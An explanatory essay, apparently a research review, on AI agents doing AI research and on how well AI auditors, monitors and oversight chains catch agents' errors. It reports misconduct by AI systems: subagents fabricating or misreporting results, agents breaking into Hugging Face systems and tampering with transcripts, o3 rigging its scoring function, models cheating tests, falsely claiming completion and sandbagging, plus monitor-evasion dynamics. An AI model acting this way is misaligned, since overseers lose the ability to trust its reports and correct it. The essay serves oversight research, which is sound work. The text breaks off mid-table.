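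The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and more credit for running experiments on rented processors. Each could also start subagents and send drafts to several AI reviewers, one of which was a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a review form. People intervened only to fix a software fault during the runs, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly.

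The agents did all the engineering themselves. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce their results. The original authors were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But they rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, called the methodological choices "bizarre, and hard to understand."

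Both projects went wrong early. The personality agent had set aside 42 hours for exploring approaches but settled on one after 5 hours. The alarm agent tried six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then decided to write a paper arguing that no such alarm was possible.

The agents rejected ideas based on tests that were too small and used artificial or hand-picked data. Suppose, for example, that three of an agent's six ideas would work, and that a quick test detects a working idea only 30% of the time. If the agent drops every idea that fails its first test, the chance that it drops all three good ones is 0.7³, or about 34%. With a larger test that detects a working idea 80% of the time, the chance is 0.2³, or less than 1%. The agents could have run larger tests, because both finished with more than half of their model credit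 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues had seen this haste in pilot runs and tried to prevent it. They set a rule that an agent couldn't start writing its paper for 48 hours, but let a subagent waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. In the personality run, the subagent waived it at the first request. Station's supervisor has almost no power to make such exceptions, which may be one reason its rule lengthened projects and this one didn't.

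### Good criticism and no change of course

The agents' own AI reviewer noticed many of the problems the experts later raised. Africa wrote that the personality traits looked hand-picked, and the AI reviewer had also called them hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, objected that a few failed attempts can't prove that no alarm would work. The AI reviewer had said much the same about the six statistics the agent tried.

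Over about fifteen rounds of review and revision, the AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One draft contained a 40-line passage that, according to the reviewer, "argues with hypothetical reviewers". Neither agent dropped its approach and started again, and they rarely passed the question to a fresh subagent without the failed attempts in its context. Africa observed during the project that the personality agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

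Checking and directing can therefore fail separately. Here the checking was fairly good, and the main agents also caught all five cases in which a subagent had made up or misreported a result. But deciding what to do about a fault takes a different skill from finding it. When a reviewer objects to hand-picked data, the agent must still choose whether to collect better data, change the question or add a sentence acknowledging the problem. Adding the sentence takes by far the least work, and it does make the paper more honest.

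The reviewer made this harder by listing serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. In the personality run, the reviewer listed 10 weaknesses in its first review and 20 in its last, as Kirgis and colleagues show in the first version of their paper. An agent that works through such a list will fix the small items and still have a paper based on the wrong data.

The AI reviewers' verdicts were less informative than their comments. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, while an outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended acceptance each time. Both agents gave the favourable verdicts too much weight in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues point out that, because both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the reviewer that rejected every draft recognised their flaws or would have rejected any paper.

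A supervisor could also keep an agent on a bad problem for too long. In Station, the supervisor can keep an agent working on one problem for 60 ticks even if nobody with good judgement has checked whether the problem is worth pursuing. The shadow agents would have needed a supervisor to stop them from dropping good ideas after one small test early on, and later to make them abandon a paper that their own reviewer kept rejecting. A fixed commitment would help with the first problem and probably make the second worse.

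Pushing an agent to keep working isn't enough either. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where the program around the agent sent it back to work with a new review whenever it stopped before using up its budget. The agent found a real dataset with the right kind of change in it, a clear improvement. But it spent most of its $3,000 testing hypotheses, ran out of credit in just over two days, and made no novel contribution.

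The team also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to study the pilot runs and improve the agents' instructions. The model made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to solve the underlying problems. Hasty conclusions from small samples had also damaged the agents' own research.

### What agents and experts think is worth studying

Both studies rely on a handful of experts, but larger comparisons also find that agents and people disagree about which research is worthwhile. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared agents' proposals with the research that scientific communities went on to publish. The agents drew on much the same literature as people and favoured similar broad directions, but seldom proposed the same concrete approaches. A test like this could penalise an original idea that everyone else has missed, but *IdeaTaste* reports that the proposals that departed from human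 research tended to be weaker. The shadow agents similarly began with hypotheses that the experts liked and then pursued them badly.

A supervisor agent that can't write good proposals could still be useful if it recognised them. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tested this with 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas. None of the three AI judges had a correlation above 0.35 with the experts on any dimension. If both sets of ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.35 means that judge and expert prefer the same idea in about 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges also gave most ideas similar, fairly favourable ratings, which are little help in choosing among them. They came closest to the experts when estimating whether a hypothesis was true. The three judges were models from 2025, so current ones may do better.

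*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports better agreement. Its AI judges agreed with human annotators in about 77% of comparisons on likely impact and 72% on originality. But the study used only two annotators and about 60 comparisons for each criterion. Each comparison was between a model's proposal and a reference proposal. If the annotators usually preferred one type of proposal, a judge could often agree with them just by favoring the same type.

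Agents may also have trouble predicting the results of their own experiments. For *rTaste* (2026), agents read a recent paper, proposed five inexpensive follow-up experiments and forecast the results. The researchers then compared the forecasts with what happened. The agents did better than a base rate, but even with their own reading and searching, their forecasts weren't measurably better than those of the same model acting as a plain judge. *rTaste* also cites a METR risk assessment of four leading AI companies, which found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

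### Why the two studies came out differently

Two of Station's six agents ran Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the shadow agents, so the models don't explain the difference. But the tests differ a great deal.

Station's score counts how many known findings appear in a report and deducts nothing for other material. A report with eight of the planning paper's eleven findings and thirty pages of trivia would score 73%, but a conference reviewer might well reject it. Kirgis and colleagues asked whether the paper as a whole made a contribution, and by that standard a few good results among weak ones may not be enough. Their reviewers did find some results interesting, such as the personality agent's finding that training a model only on the style of harmful answers didn't make it behave badly more generally.

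A rediscovery task also guarantees there is something to find. The agents get a question that has already led to a successful paper, and often the exact trained network that contains the answer. The alarm agent had to invent something that worked, and it couldn't tell whether its early failures meant the idea was bad or it hadn't tried hard enough.

The supplied materials probably helped Station's agents even more. The experts mainly criticized the shadow agents' choice of data, and Station's agents didn't have to make that choice on two of their three tasks because they received a trained model to study. On the third, they had to train their own networks and decide what to look for in them, and recovery fell to 41.9%. With only three tasks, the drop could be a coincidence, but it suggests that agents do better when people have already set up the experiment.

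The shadow evaluations have serious limits too. They covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own methods. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI. Some members of the study's core team are known for thinking it unlikely that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. The team released the reviews and many of the agents' records so that others can check its interpretation. The study's co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into their first conclusions.

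The agents also had six days to answer questions that took the original authors months. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, since the agents left much of their budget unused. The software fault wiped part of the alarm agent's working memory 14 times and the personality agent's 5 times, but both papers failed in similar ways.

Blind review would avoid some of the bias, and AI-written papers have occasionally passed it. One of three AI Scientist-v2 papers submitted to a conference workshop scored above the acceptance threshold. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a paper with a chain of six agents. Three failed partway, and the fourth produced a paper that was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a venue that required an AI system as first author. But conference review is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge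 the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

The shadow evaluations may already understate what agents can do. OpenAI estimates that the share of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026. The gains were uneven, and agents did best at jobs such as monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79% of the time. They still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), a news report on the same figures.

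Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. An even more informative test would give Station a shadow question, leave the choice of data to its agents, and have the experts review the result without knowing who wrote it. That would show whether enforced commitment and regular reassessment can produce a paper that experts accept, as well as one that contains findings they already know.

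## How reliably does one AI catch another's mistakes?

The AI reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' study raised many of the faults that the experts later found, but two papers are too few to estimate its success rate. A checker's reliability depends on both its miss rate, which is the share of real mistakes it lets through, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of sound work it flags. Both matter because a checker could get its miss rate to zero by flagging everything, or its false-positive rate to zero by flagging nothing. Measuring both requires a collection of work whose mistakes are already known, and such collections are rare.

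### Checks outside the model

Some checks don't depend on a language model's judgement. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. A test suite runs the code, and a laboratory instrument measures the sample. Ding and colleagues rank formal verifiers highest, then executable tests and physical measurements, and put a model's opinion in the bottom group. They point out that the clearest successes of recent years pair a model that generates ideas with an automatic verifier. AlphaTensor, for example, searches for faster ways to multiply matrices and accepts only algebraically valid ones.

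Each kind of check has its own gaps.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | A statement that isn't the one the researcher meant to prove |
| Test suite | The code does what the tests require | Anything that no test covers |
| Rerun of an experiment | The same code and data give the same result again | A bug or a bad choice of data, which has the same effect every time |
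| Laboratory measurement | The instrument gave this reading | A wrong conclusion about what the reading means |
| A model's opinion | Another model found no fault worth reporting | Mistakes that both models tend to make, and faults that good writing hides |

In the invented sycophancy study, every rerun would return a flip rate of 5% without showing that the chatbot had become stubborn. A model that read the conversations might notice this. A model's opinion can cover questions that no test covers, including whether the measure was sensible, but it is less reliable than a test.

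Even a physical measurement needs interpretation. A-Lab, an automated laboratory, synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds, and critics later questioned how it had identified the materials it made. Strong checks are uncommon inside automated research loops. Of the nine systems that Ding and colleagues classed as closed-loop, only one had an externally validated check within the loop, and it predates agents built on language models. In seven others the loop was a mechanical rerun, and the developers of the remaining system claimed a check that no outsider had confirmed.

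### What automated code review catches

Anthropic's automated code reviewer relies on an AI's opinion of the code. Anthropic ran it on past code changes and reports that it would have stopped roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site.

The reviewer caught a third of these bugs, all of which had got past the engineers and every other check in place at the time, so its catch rate on ordinary bugs could be a good deal higher. This test didn't count false alarms, though, and a reviewer that objected to every change would have scored 100%. The company also ran the test itself, on incidents it knew about. The sample therefore left out bugs that caused no visible incident, which are the most worrying kind in research.

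Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI used methods from aviation and nuclear safety to study the whole system around coding agents. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports two problems they found that would make any reviewer less effective. First, an agent submits its code with an explanation of what it did and why, and reviewers who read the explanation tend to accept it. (The reviewers in the Bun port avoided this because they saw only the changed lines.) Second, agents also write tests and documentation, and later agents and reviewers use all of this work as the standard for what looks normal. Tests written by an agent partly reflect that agent's judgment, so its consistent blind spots can end up in the tests that ought to expose them.

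A monitor can also catch a mistake too late. OpenAI has a frontier model monitor about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but the review arrives roughly half an hour after the session, and by then someone may have merged the code.

### An investigation that relied on AI readers

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out how the agents had behaved and why. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). This was too much for them to read, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed subagents of their own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) calls these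 analysis agents "often-unreliable".

Some of the errors were plain mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, told to look for anything interesting, returned some real findings but also many claims that didn't hold up when checked.

Other errors came from a bias that is harder to spot. GPT-5.6 Sol would often adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one transcript, an agent had attached a harmless-sounding description to a harmful code change, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent, running the same model, review the case. It made the account less accurate by suggesting that the first agent might have overstated the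 problem, since other agents had approved the change.

The agents also tended to miss what nobody had told them to look for. A general search for deception missed that some agents had made their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. The investigators later came across examples and added a search for tampering. By following up on its results, they found at least 96 cases.

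One episode gives a rough miss rate. The investigators asked an agent to trace 15 messages to the transcripts in which other agents had written them, and it succeeded for 3. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts in more detail and found 6. The first search had therefore missed at least half of the messages that could be traced, although with so few messages the true rate could be quite different.

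METR compensated mainly by checking the agents' work against information from other sources. To check whether the final set of transcripts was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from a separate record and had an agent search for who wrote each one. It found the writer, or a likely one, for 99. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so an agent developed a way to estimate them. OpenAI then supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes. In a larger test on about 139,000 known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, though the worst was off by about nine hours. When a classifier couldn't reliably tell two categories of message apart, the investigators merged them.

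They also read excerpts themselves, but the agents had selected most of them. Reading these excerpts can expose a false claim but is much less likely to expose an omission. They also couldn't rule out deliberate deception. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models under investigation, and although they noticed no case of it lying to them, they weren't confident that they would have noticed one.

METR believes that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. One of the investigators adds, in a comment reproduced in the newsletter archive The Code, that oversight wasn't easy even though the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were studying. Agents that can do a task evidently can't always explain a thousand records of other agents doing it.

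### A test with known answers

Andy Hall and Dan Thompson took METR's doubts as the starting point for an experiment in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026). To count both misses and false alarms, they gave AI auditors agent transcripts that people had already labelled.

The transcripts came from METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 runs in which agents worked on software and research problems. People reviewed 2,690 of them. The two main kinds of misbehaviour it covers are reward hacking, where an agent gets round the rules of a task to score well, and sandbagging, where an agent deliberately performs below its ability. METR found 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking among its existing runs but no clear natural case of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks and had another model edit the instruction out of the recorded reasoning.

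In METR's 2025 test, the best auditors caught 80% to 90% of the bad transcripts at a false-positive rate of 5%, which means they wrongly flagged one in twenty of the good ones. Hall and Thompson repeated the test with two of the original models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

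In one of the easy cases, OpenAI's o3 altered the function that scored its work so that every submission passed, and described the plan in its reasoning. Every auditor recognised this as reward hacking. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs at all, which is easier to notice than a missed case. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable.

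An 80% catch rate with 5% false alarms is good on a test in which bad transcripts are common, but when they are rare, most of the flagged transcripts are false alarms. Suppose a company checks 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain sabotage. The auditor catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Someone then has to review 575 flagged transcripts, of which only about one in seven is bad, and the auditor still misses 20 cases of sabotage. A stricter setting would catch some of the 20 but add many more false alarms.

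False alarms also reduce trust in warnings. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's training environments, the simulated tasks it trains its models on. More than 10% of the production mix was flagged for reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings, but reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false positives and left flawed environments in use.

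Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't a feasible solution where it is very important to catch almost every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second use works because known error rates can be corrected for. If f is the share of transcripts flagged, a the false-positive rate and c the catch rate, the share that is really bad is

(f − a) / (c − a)

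In the example, f is 5.75%, so the formula gives (0.0575 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 1%, which is correct. But the estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the auditor wrongly flagged only 4% of the company's good transcripts, the same 5.75% would mean that 2.3% were bad. The formula assumes that the auditor's error rates on new transcripts match those on the test set.

A second AI can reduce false alarms by rechecking the runs that the first one flags. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of real coding sessions, had Claude Fable draft the rules for recognising each kind of misbehaviour, tried them on 100 random runs, and then had GPT-5.6 Sol sceptically check the cases flagged as severe. This kind of check can't catch misbehaviour that the first model missed, because the second model never receives the runs that the first one passed. To catch those misses,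 the second model would also have to read every run.

### Why two checkers miss the same error

If two checkers both read everything, an error gets through only when both miss it. How often that happens depends on whether their misses are correlated. Let m be the miss rate of each checker and r the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that they miss errors independently and 1 means that they always miss the same ones. Then

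P(both miss) = m² + r·m(1 − m)

The first term is the chance that two independent checkers both miss an error. The second is the extra that comes from the correlation.

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2², or 4%. If their misses have a correlation (r) of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%. Adding the second checker still cuts missed errors from 20% to 12%, but three times as many get through as if their misses were independent.

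Dividing the formula by m gives m + r(1 − m), the chance that the second checker misses an error the first one missed. In the illustration, that is 60%. In a similar measurement, Anthropic's retrospective found that its reviewer would have missed about two thirds of the bugs that earlier checks had let through. This figure doesn't separate the effect of a high overall miss rate from the effect of correlation with the earlier checks.

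Two models' misses can be correlated even if the models reason differently, because some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of all errors are so easy that no checker misses them, and each checker misses 40% of the other half. Each checker's overall miss rate is again 20%. Even if the two are completely independent on the hard errors, both miss 16% of those, which is 8% of all errors and twice the 4% expected from the overall rates. The difference in difficulty alone produces an r of 0.25. A checker from a different company would also have trouble with the hard errors.

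Different models can also make the same mistakes, which can make it harder for one to catch another's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap, beyond the overlap that their accuracy alone would produce. It found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that a strong model learns more from a weaker one when the two know different things. The most important finding for supervision is that more capable models made more similar mistakes. A company that replaces both worker and checker with better models may therefore get fewer errors, but a larger share of those left may be errors that both models make. The evidence comes largely from benchmark questions with known answers, and models that give the same wrong answer won't necessarily overlook the same flaw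 in an experiment.

The usual response to missed mistakes is to use checkers from different model families. Wizwand's *Automated auditing on BIXBench (Verified-50)*, a leaderboard for auditors of a computational biology benchmark, covers five models from three companies. By the stricter of its two measures, each model found between 33% and 54% of the known problems, and together they found 83%.

If the five models' misses had been independent, together they would have missed about 5% of the known problems, but they missed 17%. These percentages fit a set of only 24 problems, of which the models together missed 4 where independence predicts about 1, so the gap could partly be chance. Pooling also combines the models' false findings. They reported 383 findings in total, and by the same strict measure at least half of each model's findings were wrong.

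Using models from different families is therefore worthwhile, but multiplying their miss rates isn't a reliable way to estimate how often they all miss the same mistake. It is still unknown whether a model judges another from the same company too leniently, though Hall and Thompson say they are beginning to study this.

### When the checker is weaker than the worker

So far the checkers have been about as capable as the agents they checked. Scalable oversight is meant for a harder situation, in which people trust the most capable system least and a weaker, more trusted system has to oversee it.

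*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) treats oversight as a contest between two players of different strength. It gives each model a general Elo rating for overall ability, and a separate rating for how well it does as overseer or as the overseen system in a particular game. In this framework, skill at a game rises with general ability between two plateaus. On the lower plateau a model is too weak to play at all, and on the upper one more ability makes no difference.

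They tested the idea on a version of Nim, a simple mathematical game, and then applied it to four oversight games. In Mafia, players try to work out who among them is secretly hostile. In Debate, a judge has to reach the right answer while a capable debater argues for the wrong one. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a flaw that the other player has hidden in a program. Wargames is a simulated conflict.

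Engels and colleagues used these results to estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed. In the chain, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. When the final system is 400 general Elo points stronger than the first overseer, they estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates fall further as the gap grows.

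Several layers of oversight can work better than one because each overseer faces a smaller capability gap, but every layer adds a chance of failure. The table illustrates this trade-off using invented numbers and the standard Elo formula. The final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, and the chain succeeds only if every layer does. In the last column, each overseer gets a 400-point advantage from its role, so it beats an equally capable opponent 91% of the time.

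| Layers | Gap at each layer | Success if the role brings no advantage | Success if the role is worth 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 0.03% | 27% |

An overseer with no advantage beats an equal only half the time, and extra layers make things worse. With a large advantage, four layers do far better than one, but eight do worse than four. Whether to build a chain therefore depends on how well an overseer does against its equal, which developers can measure. The METR investigation is discouraging evidence, since its analysis agents were roughly the equals of the agents they studied. The table assumes that each layer succeeds or fails independently, but models with the same blind spot could pass one error all the way up the chain.

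Games are an imperfect model of research. They make oversight look harder than it is because the overseen player is always trying to win, whereas most mistakes in research are honest. Overseers in real projects can also rerun an experiment or ask for more data. But games also make oversight look easier, because each one ends with a result that shows who was right, which let Engels and colleagues count successes. A fuzzy research question may never get such a result, and the overseer then can't learn from its failures. Backdoor Code is the game closest to actual research work, and the overseers' success rate in it was among the lowest.

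A weak supervisor may do better with a few verified answers. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* describes an experiment by Ryd and colleagues in which one team trained a model to give plausible but deliberately wrong answers in up to 90% of cases. A second team tried to restore the model's real ability using only weaker models as supervisors and ten verified answers.

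Training the model by reinforcement, which rewarded it for answers the weak supervisor approved, almost always failed. The model learned to write more convincing wrong answers. The AI co-mathematician's agents sometimes got flawed arguments past their reviewers in a similar way. A weak checker does more harm when the AI it checks can learn what it will accept. Training the model to imitate ten verified answers recovered 83% to 99% of its performance. Training it first to imitate the weak supervisor's answers, with no verified answers in that step, and then by reinforcement recovered 88% to 99%. The tasks were mathematics, science questions and programming, where the researchers could confirm the answers.

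### Who checks the checker?

A team could have a third AI check the second, but it eventually needs to know how many errors the whole arrangement misses. It can estimate the total number of errors by comparing what two checkers find, but only if they work independently. The estimate is the number of errors the first checker finds, multiplied by the number the second finds, divided by the number both find. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking the fish they catch and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch.

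Correlation between the checkers makes the estimate too low. If the two checkers from the earlier illustration, with m = 0.2 and r = 0.5, review work containing 100 errors, each finds 80, and 72 of these are the same. The estimated total is 80 × 80 / 72, or about 89. Together the checkers have found 88, so about one error seems to be left, when there are actually 12. As their blind spots overlap more, the checkers miss more errors, but the estimated number remaining falls.

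Planting errors avoids this problem, because whoever plants them knows the right answer. If a team hides 50 errors in its research records and the checker finds 40, the estimated miss rate is 20%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%, so a team that wants a precise figure needs several hundred planted errors. Queen and colleagues tested their auditor this way.

It is difficult to plant errors that are as hard to find as real ones. METR warns that the prompted examples in MALT are often obvious, and that agents might manage subtler sabotage. It considers a strong result on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks. Anthropic took more care over this when it built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 planted behaviours for testing auditors. At first, models that had learned a behaviour from invented documents admitted it in about 51% of tests,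 and those trained on example conversations in about 9%, so an auditor could have scored well just by asking. Further training reduced these rates to 1% or 2%, which makes the test more like auditing a model that hides its behaviour.

Giving the checker full logs instead of a report also helps, but how much depends on the kind of mistake. In METR's 2025 test, access to a model's reasoning was essential for detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. METR suspects this is because an agent has to cheat in its code, where a checker can see it, while an agent that holds back may leave no sign in its output. Rewriting the reasoning to be shorter, vaguer or in several languages had little effect.

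Logs are useful only if the agent can't change them. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* reports on an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden, in which an agent can break the rules and then try to hide it. More frequent audits deter some violations but give the remaining violators more reason to hide theirs, so a drop in detected cases may mean that agents are hiding violations better. Rare random audits can deter every type of agent in the model, but only if the evidence survives, the agent can't find out in advance which work will be audited, and the penalties are large enough. The model is theoretical and has no new experiment behind it, but the altered commands in the transcripts METR studied show that agents can tamper with some records, if only on a small scale. A company therefore has good reason to keep its logs where the agents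 can't write to them.

Checkers can also be tested on mistakes that got through and came to light later. These are real errors, so they are realistically hard to find, and Anthropic's retrospective on its past incidents used them this way. A research team could rerun its checkers on results that later failed to replicate. It would still have no examples of errors that nobody has discovered, and could estimate those only from planted errors.

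## Can sound-looking AI research add up to a false conclusion?

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, worry most about errors that nobody has discovered. They argue that a company could give most of its alignment research to AI agents, have people review the results, conclude that its next model is safe, and be badly wrong. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, also co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal.

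This can happen without anyone cheating. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents aren't scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, and they treat sabotage as a separate danger. They also set aside the case where the research finds no way to make the next model safe, because the company would then at least know it had failed.

The company would act on what they call an overall safety assessment, an estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely it is that the next model isn't scheming. It could be a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use), a risk report like Anthropic's, or one person's judgement. A good assessment has to be calibrated as well as favourable. If a company puts the risk at 1% for each of many models, about one in a hundred should turn out to be scheming. At first, people would compile the assessment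 from work by agents and humans. Over time, agents would write more of it, and people would review it much as a funding body reviews the results of its grants.

### From a measurement to a claim about safety

Nobody can safely deploy a powerful model to find out whether it would cause serious harm, so alignment researchers rely on indirect measures, such as tests of honesty, experiments on models they have trained to misbehave, and readings of a model's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge what the results imply about the model in use.

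That judgement can go wrong even for a simple test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57% to 84% of test runs, depending on the model, the model's reasoning mentioned that this was an evaluation. Success depended most on what the reasoning identified as the test's purpose. The success rate was 61.3% in runs where the reasoning identified the purpose correctly, and 22.8% in runs where it mistook the test for one of resisting malicious instructions.

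The test therefore made the models look less safe than they were. Hsu and Arnesen could tell only because they had records of real use for comparison, and no such records exist for a dangerous situation that has never occurred. Even with the records, the match between test cases and real ones was approximate.

The next premise is that human judgement on these questions is systematically flawed, which Bowkis and colleagues support with an example from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, without good evidence. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The example shows that a whole field can share a mistake for decades, but not how often this happens or whether experts on AI are more likely to be too confident or too worried.

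Averaging the opinions of many reviewers would cancel out most random mistakes, but it doesn't remove systematic mistakes, which reviewers all tend to make. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists likely causes of systematic mistakes, such as limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots, and asks how to keep them out of the ratings that companies use to train models.

Developers train agents partly on human ratings, so an agent whose raters consistently approve of a certain mistake will learn to make it. People with the same blind spot then review the agent's research and approve of the mistake again, so their approval can't show whether the work is correct.

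Current models present failures as successes. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of samples. People caught these failures, so they are only indirect evidence about errors that people miss.

### Why an agent's errors may be harder to find

Human research has undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect the problem to be worse when agents do the work.

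The most important cause is the pressure to win approval. Suppose an agent's papers contain 90 plain errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the plain errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 82 errors and miss 18. The table shows two possible results if developers train the agent on the reviewers' approval.

| | Plain errors | Subtle errors | Reviewers catch | Reviewers miss |
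|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 82 | 18 |
| The agent learns to avoid plain errors | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| It also learns to make errors look convincing | 9 | 25 | 11 | 23 |

In the middle row, the research has improved, though the reviewers now miss about half of the remaining errors. In the last row, the reviewers miss more errors than before training, but they find so few that they would probably think the agent had become much more reliable.

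Bowkis and colleagues don't measure which of these outcomes happens in research. The outcome in the last row is at least possible, because in Ryd and colleagues' experiment, a model that learned from a weak supervisor's approval wrote more convincing wrong answers. The outcome in the middle row would still be a good reason to use the agent, as long as nobody treated the reviewers' approval as proof.

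Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could learn the test's purpose from the name. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so information could leak in ways no reviewer would check for. These mistakes should become easier to catch with experience, since a reviewer who has seen one such file name will look for others. An agent learning from approval, by contrast, can adapt to whatever reviewers have learned to notice.

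Agents also share weights and data, so ten copies of a model are more likely to make the same mistake than ten laboratories with different training and rival theories. The same problem of correlated misses therefore affects the research as well as the checkers.

Agents also produce a lot more work, so reviewers have less time for each paper, and the larger body of evidence has more hidden connections between its parts. Finally, and most speculatively, a solution for very advanced AI might depend on concepts or patterns that people can't follow at all, in which case more careful reading wouldn't help.

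A related danger arises when agents invent the measures of success they optimise for. People chose the measure in both of Anthropic's studies of automated researchers. If an agent designs a flawed measure and nobody notices, every later study that uses it inherits the flaw.

Other differences favour agents. For example, reviewers could use the agents' logs to find errors that aren't visible in the finished paper. The five reasons therefore don't settle whether automated research would contain more undetected errors overall.

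### Ten papers with one assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even if no individual paper is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers, each giving evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Together they make a very strong case if their evidence is independent. But they might all depend on one theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

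Suppose, for illustration, that the company starts with even odds that its next model is safe. Each paper has a 0.8 probability of being favourable if the model is safe and 0.4 if it isn't. A favourable result is twice as likely from a safe model, so each one halves the odds that the model is unsafe. After ten favourable papers, the odds that it is unsafe are 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%.

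Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten papers is false, and that in this case papers come out favourable with probability 0.8 whether or not the model is safe. After n favourable papers, the odds that the model is unsafe are

0.9 × (1/2)ⁿ + 0.1

to 1. The first term halves with every new paper, but the second stays the same however many papers the agents write.

| Favourable papers | Chance the model is unsafe if the papers are independent | Chance the model is unsafe if they share the doubtful assumption |
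|---|---|---|
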